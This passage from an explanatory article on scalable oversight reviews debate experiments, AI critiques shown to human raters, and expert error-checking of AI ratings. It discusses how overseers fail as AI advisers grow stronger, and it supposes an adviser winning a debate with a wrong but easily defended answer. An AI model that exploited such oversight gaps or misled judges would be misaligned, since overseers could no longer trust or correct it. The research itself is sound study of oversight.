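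Confidence was more informative than in some of the earlier experiments. People who had read debates were correct on 61 percent of all their answers, and on 75 percent when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. Only about a quarter of their answers reached that level. An overseer could accept those and send the rest to someone else, but one in four of the accepted answers would still be wrong.

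Groups did better than individuals. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' answers by vote, accuracy rose from 43 percent before the debate to 63 percent after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

### Showing raters what an AI has found

A critic does less than a debater, in that it only points out possible faults in a piece of work, and the human rater decides whether they are real. In a 2022 study by William Saunders and colleagues, people who saw an AI's criticisms of a summary found about 50 percent more flaws than people who didn't. *FindTheFlaws* notes that this task was fairly simple. Most people can check whether a summary leaves something out once they know what to look for.

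A later trial shows how strongly such criticisms can affect raters. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five people reviewed video advertisements made by AI. When they could see the faults that other AI systems had flagged, the majority marked the product as wrong in 58 percent of scenes. When the flags were hidden, reviewers marked it as wrong in 26 percent of the same scenes on average. One person who reviewed the advertisements both ways marked the product as wrong in 57 percent of scenes with the flags and 19 percent without.

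The reviewers may have missed many real faults without help, or the flags may only have lowered their threshold for calling something a fault, like the hint that patients may have cancer. Reviewers also added little to the AI's flags, which already covered 91 percent of the scenes in which anyone marked the product as wrong. They would probably have missed any fault that the AI missed.

Even experts miss many of an AI's mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately altered some of the ratings. The experts detected 29 percent of the errors when the rating was off by two points and 55 percent when it was off by four. The study did not include laypeople, who would presumably detect fewer.

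### Whether checking is easier than producing

Optimists about oversight often argue that judging a good answer takes less skill than producing one. In his game, Alex found it much easier to decide whether a suggested move would improve his position than to think of the best move himself. If this holds generally, a judge can supervise a more capable system, particularly if a second system points out the first one's mistakes.

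How much easier checking is depends on what the judge has to recognise. Judges already have the skills to check a claim by reading a quotation from a story or looking up two verbs in a dictionary. But to reject the first solution for the falling block, a judge has to notice that the block is still moving when the forces balance. A student needs much the same inferred cue to solve the problem, so a judge who lacks the expert's representation has little advantage over the student.

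An opposing adviser could supply the missing cue by saying, "The block doesn't stop there." But the first adviser could reply that an object stops when the forces on it balance, which sounds just as reasonable. The judge would then have to know that balanced forces keep a block from speeding up or slowing down, not from moving. Each answer may depend on another piece of physics. The debate helps only if it reaches a point the judge can settle before running out of time or patience, as Max did.

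*FindTheFlaws* raises the possibility that an adviser can recognise the right answer from many subtle patterns but be unable to explain it. A wrong answer that is easier to defend could then win the debate. Suppose one adviser correctly senses that a mammogram is abnormal but can't say where, as radiologists sometimes do after a brief glance. The other points to one patch of tissue after another and explains why each looks healthy. A lay judge would probably believe the second adviser.

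The difficulty may also increase as the advisers improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a study by Joshua Engels and colleagues of four oversight games, including debate. For the same gap in ability, debate worked best, but in every game the overseer succeeded less often as the other side grew stronger. The overseers were AI systems, so the rate of decline may not apply to people. In the chess games, Max also had stronger advisers than Alex and understood less of what they told him. But each played only one game, so we can't separate the effect of the gap from everything else that went wrong.
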